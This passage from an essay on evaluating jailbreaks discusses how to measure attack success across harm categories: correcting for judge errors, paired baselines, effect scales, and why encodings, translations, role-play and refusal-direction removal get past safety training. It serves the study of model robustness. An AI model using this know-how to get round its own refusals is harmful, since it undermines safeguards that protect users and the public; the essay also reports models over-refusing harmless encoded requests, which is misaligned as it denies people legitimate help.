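The same classifier was right 90% of the time on Gao's responses. Much of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues chose which responses to label. They first ran a StrongREJECT classifier on every response and had people label only the ones it flagged, because most of the others were obvious refusals. This removed nearly all the easy cases, so the four judges had to distinguish real successes from the StrongREJECT classifier's false alarms.

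Suppose a technique produces 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that every judge gets right. If a judge is right on only half of the other 100, its overall accuracy is still 95%, but the measured success rate could be far off. For example, if 50 of those 100 responses are harmful and the judge flags all 100, the evaluator will report a success rate of 10% when the true rate is 5%.

Nobody checked the responses that the StrongREJECT classifier passed as safe, so the study also can't measure how many harmful responses the classifier missed, and its true positive rate is unknown. The study reports the other judges' misses among the responses the classifier flagged, but these may be quite different from their misses overall.

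The paper's label counts are also inconsistent. It gives the total as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another, and the two batches of labels (2,370 and 4,272) add up to the first figure. It describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when the counts imply the reverse. The StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged every response in the set, so its precision was 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are. The counts seem more likely to be right, since the paper notes that labels became rarer as the harm rating rose.

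Using several judges may not solve the problem. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the four judges nearly always agreed with one another but not with people. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either. It helped more to keep only the 41 of the 100 requests that were easiest to judge, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. But if the easy requests were mostly about a few kinds of harm, a benchmark built this way would lose the categories an evaluator needs to compare.

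### Correcting the observed rate

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

t = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This works as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. For the weapons example at the start, (36% − 25%) ÷ (80% − 25%) gives the true rate of 20%. Lee and colleagues take the formula from a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, where the share of people who test positive likewise differs from the share who are ill.

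Gao and Schwinn and colleagues recommend a simpler correction, multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed successes. It works well for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's data, turning 53% into 44%, close to the true figure of 45%. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it turns 8% into just under 8%, because nearly all of that judge's errors are misses, as Gao acknowledges. Dividing the result by recall would restore the missed successes.

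Precision also depends on how common success is, so it does not carry over well from one category to another. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 in every category, and a technique succeeds on 50% of fraud requests and 5% of weapons requests. The judge's precision is about 95% on fraud but only 49% on weapons, where most responses are safe. The observed rate for weapons is 9.25%. Multiplying it by the precision from fraud lowers it only to 8.8%, while the error-rate formula gives the true rate of 5%.

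Lee and colleagues simulated a case where the labeled responses had a different true rate from the responses under test. Of the methods they compared, only the formula remained unbiased. One of the others, prediction-powered inference, adds the average difference between human and automated verdicts in the labeled set to the observed rate. That difference changes with the true rate, even if the judge behaves the same way.

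The formula is valid only if the TPR and FPR are the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues warn that differences in response length, style or prompt type might violate this condition, and suggest estimating separate error rates for different groups of responses. Separate rates are essential for comparing harms. If an evaluator corrected the weapons result in the opening example with the error rates from fraud, the observed 36% would become 36.5%, slightly further from the true 20%. An evaluator needs human labels from each category, and from both plain and transformed prompts.

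### The cost of correcting

Correction makes the result less precise, because dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies any random error. The error rates are also estimates. If an evaluator has n automated verdicts, an observed rate p, and human labels for m₀ safe and m₁ unsafe responses, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + t² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

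Running the judge on more responses reduces only the first term. The other two depend on the number of human labels. When most responses are safe, the FPR term usually matters more, so it helps to label more safe responses than unsafe ones.

If the labels are a random sample of the very responses under test, the evaluator can use them in other ways. One is to ignore the judge and report the share that people called unsafe. Another is to use the judge to divide the responses into two groups, estimate the true rate in each, and combine them:

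t = (share flagged × unsafe share of flagged responses) + (share not flagged × unsafe share of the others)

The table gives each method's approximate 95% margin of error, assuming 200 randomly chosen labels, a true rate of 20% and a very large number of automated verdicts. The two judges are the ones from the opening example.

| Method | Judge with TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05 | Judge with TPR 0.80, FPR 0.25 |
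|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | ±5.5 points |
| Error-rate formula | ±3.9 points | ±10.8 points |
| Flagged and unflagged groups | ±3.2 points | ±4.9 points |

With the worse judge, the error-rate formula gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the automated verdicts and using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same in real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the formula to beat using the same number of human labels directly. One judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

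Combining the two groups does best in both columns, but it relies on labels from the same category and condition. The error-rate formula is more useful when an evaluator has to use labels from another category or condition and has good reason to think the judge makes the same errors in both.

### The MLCommons judge

Maple and colleagues checked their judge, an ensemble of language models, against human labels on 859 responses. It flagged 37.9% of the safe responses as violations and missed 16.4% of the actual violations. They acknowledge that language-model judges tend to classify safe responses as unsafe.

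Over the whole benchmark, the judge flagged 18.65% of responses under attack. Applying the formula gives

(18.65% − 37.9%) ÷ (83.6% − 37.9%) = −42%

Correcting the baseline of 11.08% with the judge's error rates from the 859 labeled responses gives −59%. A rate cannot be negative, so those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own responses. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, even if all of them were safe.

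Correcting only the Resilience Gap can hide this. If the error rates are the same at baseline and under attack, the FPR cancels out, and the observed gap of 7.57 points becomes 7.57 ÷ 0.457, or 16.6 points. The corrected gap looks plausible even though it is the difference between two impossible numbers.

In some parts of the benchmark, the FPR must have been very low. For violent crimes, the judge flagged 3 of the 192 responses to plain prompts. Even if all three were false alarms, its FPR on those responses was about 1.6%. The labeled set may have contained an unusually large share of borderline responses or responses to techniques that confuse the judge. Either would make the set useful for improving the judge but unsuitable for correcting the results.

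The true effects are therefore quite uncertain. Suppose the judge catches 83.6% of violations. If its FPR is 5% both at baseline and under attack, the true Resilience Gap is 9.6 points, larger than the published one. But if its FPR is 3% at baseline and 10% under attack, the true gap is only 1.7 points. Maple and colleagues list the judge's behavior as one possible reason three of the larger models appeared safer under attack than at baseline.

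Comparisons between categories are just as sensitive to judge errors. The published success rates under attack range from 14.78% to 22.66%. If the true rate were 12% in every category and the judge always caught 83.6% of violations, a false positive rate that varied between about 5% and 14% would produce that entire range. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published error rates don't rule it out. Varying errors could also be hiding larger differences between categories.

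### Drawing human labels by category and condition

To measure a technique's effect on several harms, an evaluator needs human labels for each harm category in both conditions (plain and transformed), or 22 combinations for eleven categories. Spread evenly, Maple and colleagues' 859 labels would give each combination about 39. If 20% of responses were unsafe, only about eight of those 39 would be, and a judge that caught seven of them could have a TPR anywhere from 47% to over 99%.

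Within each combination, the evaluator should draw responses at random from both the flagged and unflagged groups, and record the size of each group. Suppose the judge flags 360 of 1,000 weapons responses. People label 90 of the flagged responses and find 40 unsafe, then label 80 of the 640 unflagged responses and find 5 unsafe. The estimated true rate is (0.36 × 40/90) + (0.64 × 5/80), or 20%. Pooling the labels would give 45 out of 170, or 26%, because flagged responses make up more than half of the labeled sample but only about a third of all responses.

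Checking unflagged responses matters most in categories where models nearly always refuse, because a few missed harms make the most difference there. In the MLCommons results, the judge flagged 5.21% of responses to plain prompts about child sexual exploitation. If graders checked 60 of the unflagged responses and found nothing unsafe, up to about 5% of the unflagged responses could still be unsafe, and the true rate could be nearly twice the observed one. Finding none in 300 would lower that limit to about 1%.

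Nguyen and colleagues recommend labeling both a representative sample and cases on which judges disagree. The disputed cases help developers find out why a judge fails, but it is best to keep them separate because including them in the representative sample would exaggerate the judge's error rates. The evaluator should also spread the labels over as many base prompts and target models as possible.

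Human graders should not know the judge's verdict or, ideally, whether the prompt was transformed, although the response will sometimes make this obvious. They need the base prompt and the written rules for the category, and for weapons they also need subject expertise. If two people grade each response independently, the evaluator can see whether people disagree more about some harms than others. Where they do, the human labels are less reliable, and some of the judge's apparent errors may be the graders' mistakes.

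Evaluators who adjust a judge's instructions or threshold after seeing the labels need a fresh set of labels to measure its errors, just as they shouldn't score a technique on the prompts they used to tune it. For each combination, they should then publish four counts: flagged and unsafe, flagged and safe, unflagged and unsafe, and unflagged and safe. With these counts and the total numbers flagged and unflagged, readers could redo the correction by any of the methods above.

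If the labeling budget is small, it is better to compare fewer harms. An evaluator with 859 labels could compare two harms, such as weapons and non-violent crimes, each with and without a technique. Putting about 215 labels into each of these four combinations would reveal far more about transfer between the two harms than putting 39 into each of 22 combinations.

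## Baseline rates that differ between harm categories

Even with a perfect judge, attack success rates would not be comparable across harms, because models answer many more requests about some harms than about others even without a jailbreak. Comparisons between models have the same problem, since some models answer more of these requests than others.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent 100 harmful requests to each of four small open-weight models, both in plain words and in an encoding that replaces letters with lookalike characters. In plain words, Tülu 3 refused 95% of the requests and Mistral 7B only 38%. All four models refused between 91% and 99% of the encoded requests, so the encoded results alone make them seem about equally robust. The encoding made almost no difference to Tülu 3's refusal rate but more than doubled Mistral's.

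### Comparing each prompt with itself

Maple and colleagues send every base prompt to each target model both in transformed form and in plain words, using the same settings, so neither condition has harder prompts.

Pairing also shows which responses changed. A response can stay safe, stay unsafe, turn from safe to unsafe, or turn from unsafe to safe, and

Resilience Gap = share that turned unsafe − share that turned safe

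Suppose a jailbreak raises the unsafe rate on 100 prompts from 40% to 50%. That could mean 10 responses turned unsafe and none turned safe, or that 30 turned unsafe and 20 turned safe. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AILuminate Security*, which introduced the Resilience Gap, that many changes in both directions mean a model's resistance to jailbreaks is fairly independent of its safety on plain requests. But some of the changes may come from randomness in the model's output. Sending the plain prompts twice would show how often responses change without a jailbreak.

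McNemar's test, which Zhang and colleagues use, counts only the responses that changed. If the technique had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 would then be about 0.2%, compared with about 20% for 30 to 20. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 40% with 50% would get a probability of about 16% in both cases.

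A small benchmark can establish little about one model, because the test reaches significance at the usual 5% level only if at least six responses change, all in the same direction. With 24 prompts in a category and one response to each, a technique would have to add at least 25 percentage points to the baseline rate before an evaluator could be confident that it had any effect on that model in that category.

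The baseline also needs as many attempts as the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2. With one response per request, their StrongREJECT-style judge counted no successes. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one success for half the requests, and an informal reading put the figure at 42%. They recommend reporting baselines with both a single response and the same number of responses as the attack.

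Giving a technique more attempts than the plain prompt can make its effect appear to differ between categories. Suppose a technique has no effect, but the evaluator tries it five times per request and the plain prompt only once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success for weapons and a 20% chance for hate, the technique will appear to add about 8 percentage points for weapons and 47 for hate.

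### The MLCommons results on four scales

Evaluators can compare a baseline rate b with a success rate under attack a in at least four ways:

- Difference (the Resilience Gap): a − b
- Ratio: a ÷ b
- Odds ratio: [a ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ [b ÷ (1 − b)]
- Share of safe responses lost: (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

The odds are the number of unsafe responses for each safe one, so a rate of 20% means odds of 0.25. The table lists all eleven harm categories in the MLCommons benchmark, from lowest baseline to highest. Maple and colleagues published the two rates and the gap, and the last three columns follow from the rates.

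| Harm category | Baseline | Under attack | Gap (points) | Ratio | Odds ratio | Safe responses lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 10.7 | 12.6 | 15.3% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 14.7% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 10.1% |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 10.3% |
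| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 12.7% |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 9.4% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 10.0% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.0% |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.5% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −3.3% |
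| All categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 8.5% |

These figures pool eleven techniques, so they illustrate the method but don't show how well any one technique transfers. They also pool very different models. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, while the average over all eight was 7.57, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero.

Attacks had the most effect on violent crimes and weapons on all four scales, but the order of some categories in between depends on the scale. Non-violent crimes have a larger gap than child sexual exploitation (11.59 points against 9.57) but a smaller odds ratio (about 2.6 against 3.2). The attacks added fewer unsafe responses per hundred for child sexual exploitation but, from a lower baseline, multiplied the odds of one by more. This reversal is fragile, since two more unsafe baseline responses about child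 sexual exploitation would have lowered its odds ratio to about 2.6 as well.

Different scales can also give different results on whether attacks affect harm categories equally, as the ASR and the Resilience Gap do in these data. Attacks removed about 10% of the safe responses for both intellectual property and child sexual exploitation, which suggests excellent transfer on that scale, but the odds ratios differ, at 1.8 and 3.2 respectively.

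Medical researchers have long had the same problem. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* gives the example of a blood pressure treatment that multiplies the risk of stroke by 0.6, both for people with a 20% risk and for those with a 1.5% risk. The risk ratio is the same in both groups, but the risk falls by 8 percentage points in the first group and by 0.6 percentage points in the second.

### The case for counting lost safe responses

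It makes sense to study transfer by measuring the share of safe responses that a jailbreak turns unsafe, because a jailbreak can only do damage where the model would otherwise have responded safely.

Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces this idea to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist who proposed an equivalent formula for insect sprays in 1925. Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, argued for its use in medicine in 1958. She recommended measuring the harm from smoking as a share of the people who would have survived if they hadn't smoked, and the benefit of a vaccine as a share of the people who would have caught the disease without it.

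*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* uses Russian roulette as a model, in which everyone who would otherwise survive has a one-in-six chance of being shot. In a group with a 2% risk of dying from other causes, the game adds about 16 percentage points to the death rate, while in a group with a 50% risk it adds about 8. The game is equally dangerous for both groups, but only the share of would-be survivors it kills, one-sixth in each group, shows this.

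Huitfeldt explains that this measure is stable across groups only if the cause never prevents the outcome, and whatever makes someone susceptible to the cause is unrelated to their baseline risk and about equally common in each group. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) acknowledges that this model will rarely describe reality perfectly.

Both conditions are doubtful for jailbreaks. A technique can turn an unsafe response into a safe one, for example if the model doesn't understand the transformed prompt. Susceptibility might also be related to the baseline, since a jailbreak may work more easily on a request the model sometimes answers without one than on a request it always refuses. I would still start with this measure for a technique that mainly raises the unsafe rate, but report the others as well.

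### Ceilings and floors

For each of the four scales, the table shows what the unsafe rate under attack would be if a technique had the same effect on that scale in every category.

| Baseline | Adds 15 points | Doubles the rate | Odds ratio of 3 | Removes a fifth of safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 4% | 6% | 22% |
| 20% | 35% | 40% | 43% | 36% |
| 50% | 65% | 100% | 75% | 60% |
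| 90% | Impossible | Impossible | 96% | 92% |

A technique can't add 15 points to a 90% baseline or double it, because no rate can exceed 100%. An evaluator who expects equal gaps or ratios across categories will therefore find a smaller effect where the baseline is very high, however good the technique is. In Chu and colleagues' tests, for example, the baseline for impersonation was 88%, so the largest possible gap was 12 points.

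The odds ratio and the share of safe responses lost never predict impossible rates when an attack raises risk, but they may still be wrong. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, note that the usual assumptions of a constant ratio or a constant odds ratio are purely empirical and have no theory behind them. A constant odds ratio also implies that an attack adds the most percentage points at moderate baselines. In the table, an odds ratio of 3 adds about 4 points to a baseline of 2%, 25 points to one of 50%, and 6 points to one of 90%.

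Maple and colleagues correctly caution that categories with high baselines have less room to rise, but this explains little of their data. The rate for sexual content, which has the highest baseline, fell even though it could have risen by almost 80 points.

The floor at zero probably matters more, because a category's unsafe rate cannot fall by more than its baseline. If a model recognized a technique and refused every transformed prompt, the gap would be −1.56 points for violent crimes and −20.31 for sexual content, even though the model behaved identically in both. The ratio would be zero in every category, which describes this behavior better. This fits Sheps's advice to use a different measure when an intervention lowers the risk.

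### Which scale suits which decision

A developer who wants to know how many more harmful responses a technique will cause should use the absolute difference. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* argues that absolute differences are also the most relevant measure for patients. In its example, a treatment reduces everyone's risk by a quarter, but doctors must treat 100 typical patients to prevent one bad outcome, compared with only 20 high-risk patients. In the MLCommons results, attackers would need about 7 attempts to get one additional unsafe response on weapons, and about 50 to get one on suicide and self-harm.

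Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release should look at the rate of unsafe responses under attack rather than the increase over baseline. For privacy, the attacks added little, but about a fifth of responses were still unsafe.

The ratio is useful when the consequences grow in proportion to the number of unsafe responses. For example, a team that reviews reports of harmful output might need to know whether its workload will double. But the ratio depends on whether we count unsafe or safe responses. For violent crimes, the unsafe rate rose almost elevenfold while the safe rate fell by only 15%.

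The odds ratio avoids this problem, since swapping safe and unsafe only inverts it. It also works well in statistical models that cover many categories. But it is hard to interpret, and pooling categories can change it even when it is the same in every category. Suppose a technique raises the unsafe rate from 10% to 50% for fraud and from 50% to 90% for hate. The odds ratio is 9 in both categories. With equal numbers of prompts, the combined rate rises from 30% to 70%, which is an odds ratio of only about 5.4. Pooling several models, as MLCommons did, can have the same effect. The difference in rates doesn't have this flaw, since the overall difference is the average of the category differences when categories are equally sized.

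To compare a technique's effect across harms, an evaluator should choose a scale before seeing the results and publish the rates with and without the technique for every category. Readers can then calculate the effect on other scales.

### How little a low baseline rests on

The 1.56% baseline for violent crimes comes from 3 unsafe responses out of 192. One more unsafe response would have lowered the odds ratio from 12.6 to about 9.4, and one fewer would have raised it to about 19. Either change would have moved the gap by only half a percentage point.

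Random variation could easily produce changes larger than this. If the 192 responses were independent, three unsafe ones would be compatible with a true baseline from about 0.3% to 4.5%. Even if the rate under attack were known exactly, the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 60. If the judge wrongly flagged all three, the true baseline could be zero, and neither the ratio nor the odds ratio would be defined. Statisticians often add half a response to each count to avoid dividing by zero, but the added half-response then largely determines the result.

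The uncertainty is greater still because each category's 192 responses come from only 24 prompts. Chance could account for somewhere between about an eighth and nearly all of the variation in the eleven baselines. The lower figure would apply if all the responses were independent. The higher one would apply if all eight models always agreed on whether to answer a given prompt, because each category would then have only 24 independent results.

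A different set of prompts and models can therefore produce a very different ranking of categories. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, Goel and colleagues tested 39 models on 1,200 prompts and found a baseline of 24.82% for violent crimes, the third highest of twelve categories. In version 1.0, violent crimes had the lowest baseline, while hate rose from the lowest to the joint second highest. The judges also differed, so these changes can't all come from the prompts, but they make it hard to treat a baseline as a fixed property of a harm.

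Testing more techniques doesn't make the baseline more precise, because every technique is compared with the same baseline responses. Maple and colleagues identify the baseline as the smallest sample in their benchmark and the easiest to enlarge. Repeating each plain prompt would reduce the effect of randomness in the models' output, and adding new prompts would also reduce the influence of any single prompt.

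### Choosing prompts by earlier responses

Selecting prompts by how models have already responded to them can make an effect appear where none exists, because of regression to the mean. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with an extremely high midterm score, who will on average get a less extreme score on the final because good luck probably contributed to the first result. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that, without a comparison group, such a change is easily mistaken for the effect of a program.

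Suppose an evaluator sends each plain prompt to a model once, keeps only those the model refused, and assumes their baseline rate of unsafe responses is zero. If the model gives an unsafe response to each hate prompt 20% of the time and to each weapons prompt 2% of the time, some of the refusals happened by chance. A technique that did nothing would then appear to succeed on about 20% of the hate prompts and 2% of the weapons prompts.

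The solution is to send the selected prompts again in plain words and use the new responses as the baseline. Maple and colleagues chose prompts based on the responses of twelve screening models, but then measured a new baseline on the eight target models, so luck in the screening should not bias the Resilience Gap.

Filtering prompts by their screening results can still make the baselines of two categories look more similar than they are. For example, an evaluator might start with two categories of 1,000 prompts each, where every prompt has a 4% chance of an unsafe response in one category and a 50% chance in the other. The MLCommons filter drops prompts with fewer than two unsafe responses, then keeps the 75 with the fewest from each category. The selected prompts will have had unsafe rates of about 17% and 24% in the screening, but when the evaluator tests them again, the rates will return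 to about 4% and 50%.

### When attacks seem to make models safer

Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative Resilience Gaps. Maple and colleagues offer three possible explanations besides chance. The model may have misinterpreted the transformed prompt, it may have detected the jailbreak, or the judge may have misinterpreted a disguised response. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

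The possible explanations for a low jailbreak success rate have different implications for safety. A model that fails to understand a cipher might become vulnerable as it becomes more capable. A model that recognizes jailbreaks might be safer in practice, but it might also refuse legitimate requests with a similar format. If the judge missed harmful responses, the model may not be safer.

Zhang and colleagues tested one of these possibilities by applying the same encoding to harmless requests on similar topics. Mistral 7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests, but it also refused 63% of the encoded harmless ones, compared with 1% of the harmless ones in plain words. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of both encoded sets. An evaluator who sent only harmful requests might credit either model with detecting harm through the encoding, even though Llama did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless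 ones.

They also tested the encoding's usual prompt template with the request left in plain words. Adding the template raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests from 10% to 83%, but Qwen 2.5 7B's barely changed, from 11% to 12%. The wording around a request can therefore cause most of the refusals in one model and almost none in another.

A study of transfer would benefit from running harmless prompts about the subject of each harm category through the same technique. If a technique has a gap of −15 points for sexual content and −1 for violent crimes, but the model also refuses nearly all harmless prompts on both subjects, the gaps probably differ only because the baselines do.

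### Do the most-refused harms have the most to lose?

Violent crimes and weapons had the lowest baselines and the largest gaps. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks disguise a request so that the model no longer recognizes it, and therefore remove the most refusals in the categories that models otherwise refuse most often.

The gaps are weak evidence for that, though it sounds plausible. The baselines vary by almost 19 points and the rates under attack by only 8. When you subtract widely varying baselines from similar rates, the lowest baselines tend to leave the largest gaps. The correlation between baseline and gap is −0.91, but with this much variation in each set of rates, it would have been at least that strong even if the eleven rates under attack had been assigned to the categories at random.

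In version 0.5, a large gap again accompanied a low baseline, but in a different harm category. Hate had the lowest baseline and the largest gap, at 25.71 points, while violent crimes had a slightly below-average gap of 19.33 points.

The higher baseline for violent crimes also can't explain much of the difference between its gap and the one for sexual content. Models gave safe responses to 98% of plain prompts about violent crimes and 80% of those about sexual content. If attacks had removed the same 8.5% of safe responses in every category, the gaps would have been 8.4 points for violent crimes and 6.8 for sexual content. The actual gaps were 15.11 and −2.64, so attacks must have removed a larger share of the safe responses for violent crimes.

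The rates under attack are fairly similar across harms, as they should be if models no longer recognize what a disguised request is about, so that explanation could still be right. But a judge that often flags safe responses to strange-looking prompts could also make the rates more alike, as could averaging over eleven techniques and eight models.

A better test would examine one technique and one model at a time, and collect two separate sets of responses to the plain prompts. The evaluator could use one set to rank the categories by how often the model refuses, and the other to measure the share of safe responses lost. If the model happened to refuse unusually often in one set, that would then no longer both lower a category's baseline and inflate its measured effect. If the most-refused categories still lost the largest share, and human graders confirmed the responses were unsafe, that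 would be much stronger evidence that disguising a request matters most for the harms models normally guard against best.

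## Why the same transformation can work in one category and fail in another

Suppose a technique works on fraud but mostly fails on weapons, and the evaluator has ruled out the prompts, the judge and the baseline as the cause. At least four explanations remain. The developer may have trained the model to refuse weapons requests in more forms than fraud requests. The model may fail to interpret the transformed weapons prompts. It may interpret them correctly but give poor answers. Or a separate filter may block the exchange.

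The table shows how each could produce the same result. In these invented figures, the technique gets useful answers to 36 of 100 fraud prompts and 9 of 100 weapons prompts.

| Prompts left, out of 100 | Fraud | Weapons, more refusals | Weapons, less understanding | Weapons, worse answers | Weapons, with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass any filter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Model understands | 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
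| Model doesn't refuse | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Answer is useful | 36 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the weapons answers are merely worse, a judge that doesn't check correctness will count 40 successes for each harm, and transfer will look perfect. The stages also overlap in practice, since some filters check the answer as well as the prompt, and a model may refuse a prompt because it can't parse it.

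### Refusals that cover only some forms

In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two ways that safety training fails. Zhu, Wang and colleagues note in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) that much of the later research targets one or the other. One is competing objectives, where a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalization, where the model has learned to read text in many forms, including rare languages and codes, but to refuse harmful requests in only some of them.

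Mismatched generalization could easily make a jailbreak work on one kind of harm but not another. A developer might train a model to refuse weapons requests in forty languages but defamation requests only in English. Translating a request would then get past the model's refusals for defamation but not for weapons, even though the model could interpret both kinds of translated request.

This explanation holds only if refusals learned for one harm don't generalize to others. If a model has a single mechanism for refusing, learning to refuse translated weapons requests should also make it refuse translated defamation requests.

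Early research suggested a single mechanism for refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) controlled refusal. Removing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could do the same. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

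In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate activation directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three small open-weight models. These included refusals of hate speech, help with crime, unqualified advice and requests too incomplete to answer. The directions differed, though the safety-related ones tended to resemble one another. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse most requests, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the models phrased the refusal.

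Removing a direction had much less uniform effects. In a combined test, removing the hate speech direction eliminated 0.4% to 19% of refusals, depending on the model, and removing the crime direction eliminated 14% to 48%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds eliminated 70% to 87%.

These results are consistent with refusals sharing a common core, with additional parts for particular kinds of request. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reached a similar view by comparing refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. Both types shared a commitment to decline, and features specific to each emerged sharply in the model's final layers. A jailbreak that disabled the shared part would probably work on many harms, while one that hid the subject of a request might work only on harms the model recognizes less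 easily.

The evidence is still weak for the harms that matter most here, because none of Joad and colleagues' eleven kinds isolates weapons, child sexual exploitation or self-harm. Their results are also hard to reconcile. They write that removing a general safety direction made refusals of safety-related requests collapse, but in the combined test the same direction eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals. Training may also affect how separate refusals are across categories. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a model with a different refusal marker for each category and could then control refusals in several categories separately.

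Researchers could test the coverage explanation using two copies of an open-weight model that answers both fraud and weapons requests when they are translated. They would train one copy to refuse translated fraud requests and the other to refuse the same number of plain fraud requests. If the first copy then refused many more translated weapons requests than the second, learning to refuse translated requests for one harm would carry over to another, and uneven coverage would be a poor explanation. If the first copy only became more likely to refuse translated fraud requests, uneven coverage would be a good explanation.

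### Prompts the model can't read

In the MLCommons results, role-play and templates had a mean unsafe-response rate of 35.7%, and structured wrappers had 32.8%. Encoding tricks, direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and small changes to the text had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the overall baseline of 11.08%.

Maple and colleagues suggest that when an encoding works in one category and fails in another, the cause may be a capability threshold rather than refusal. Below the threshold, the model can't decode the prompt and gives a harmless reply. Above it, the attack succeeds unless safety training covers the encoded form.

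The threshold might differ between harms, although the MLCommons totals can't show this. A request full of chemical names is probably harder to decode than one for an insulting poem, because a model can guess a garbled everyday word from context more easily than a garbled technical term.

There is good evidence that decoding failures matter in general. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic examined transcripts of three Claude models answering difficult science questions under various jailbreaks. Success at decoding a question correlated strongly with answering it correctly (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

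### Testing with harmless requests

An evaluator can measure a model's understanding of transformed prompts by applying the same transformation to harmless requests. These requests should match the harmful prompts in length, vocabulary and type of task, and have answers that are easy to check. For weapons, they might be questions about industrial safety rules, and for child sexual exploitation, questions about how schools report suspected abuse. The model also has to answer the untransformed requests correctly, because otherwise a wrong answer to the transformed version might have nothing to do with the transformation.

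In the invented example where the model understands fewer weapons prompts, these controls would show that it understands 80% of the transformed fraud prompts and 20% of the transformed weapons prompts. Dividing the share it doesn't refuse by the share it understands gives 50% for both fraud (40 ÷ 80) and weapons (10 ÷ 20). The model's refusals are equally weak against both harms, and a later model that understood every prompt might answer half of the weapons requests.

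This calculation assumes that the harmless prompts are exactly as readable as the harmful ones and that the model never responds unsafely to a prompt it has misread. It is also imprecise in small tests. With 24 harmless prompts in a category, an 80% rate of understanding has a margin of error of about 16 points.

Refusals of harmless prompts need to be counted separately from wrong answers, because a model may be refusing because of the prompt's form, as Llama 3.1 8B seemed to in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If a model refuses transformed harmless prompts about weapons far more often than those about fraud, it is probably reacting to the subject as well. Maple and colleagues say they may test refusals triggered by a jailbreak's characteristics separately from those triggered by the harm.

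Harmless controls can show whether a model understands the transformed prompts, but not whether it would refuse a harmful request it understood. If a model correctly answers 95% of the harmless weapons prompts but almost none of the harmful ones, failure to understand is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

### Answers that lose their value

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers worse, which matters more for some harms than others. Suppose a technique lowers the model's accuracy on each step of a ten-step procedure from 98% to 92%. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps are right falls from 82% to 43%. By contrast, a hateful speech would be about as harmful with a few more factual errors.

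*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives this loss a definition:

- Jailbroken utility = correct answers ÷ all answers obtained by successful jailbreaks
- Jailbreak tax = (baseline utility − jailbroken utility) ÷ baseline utility

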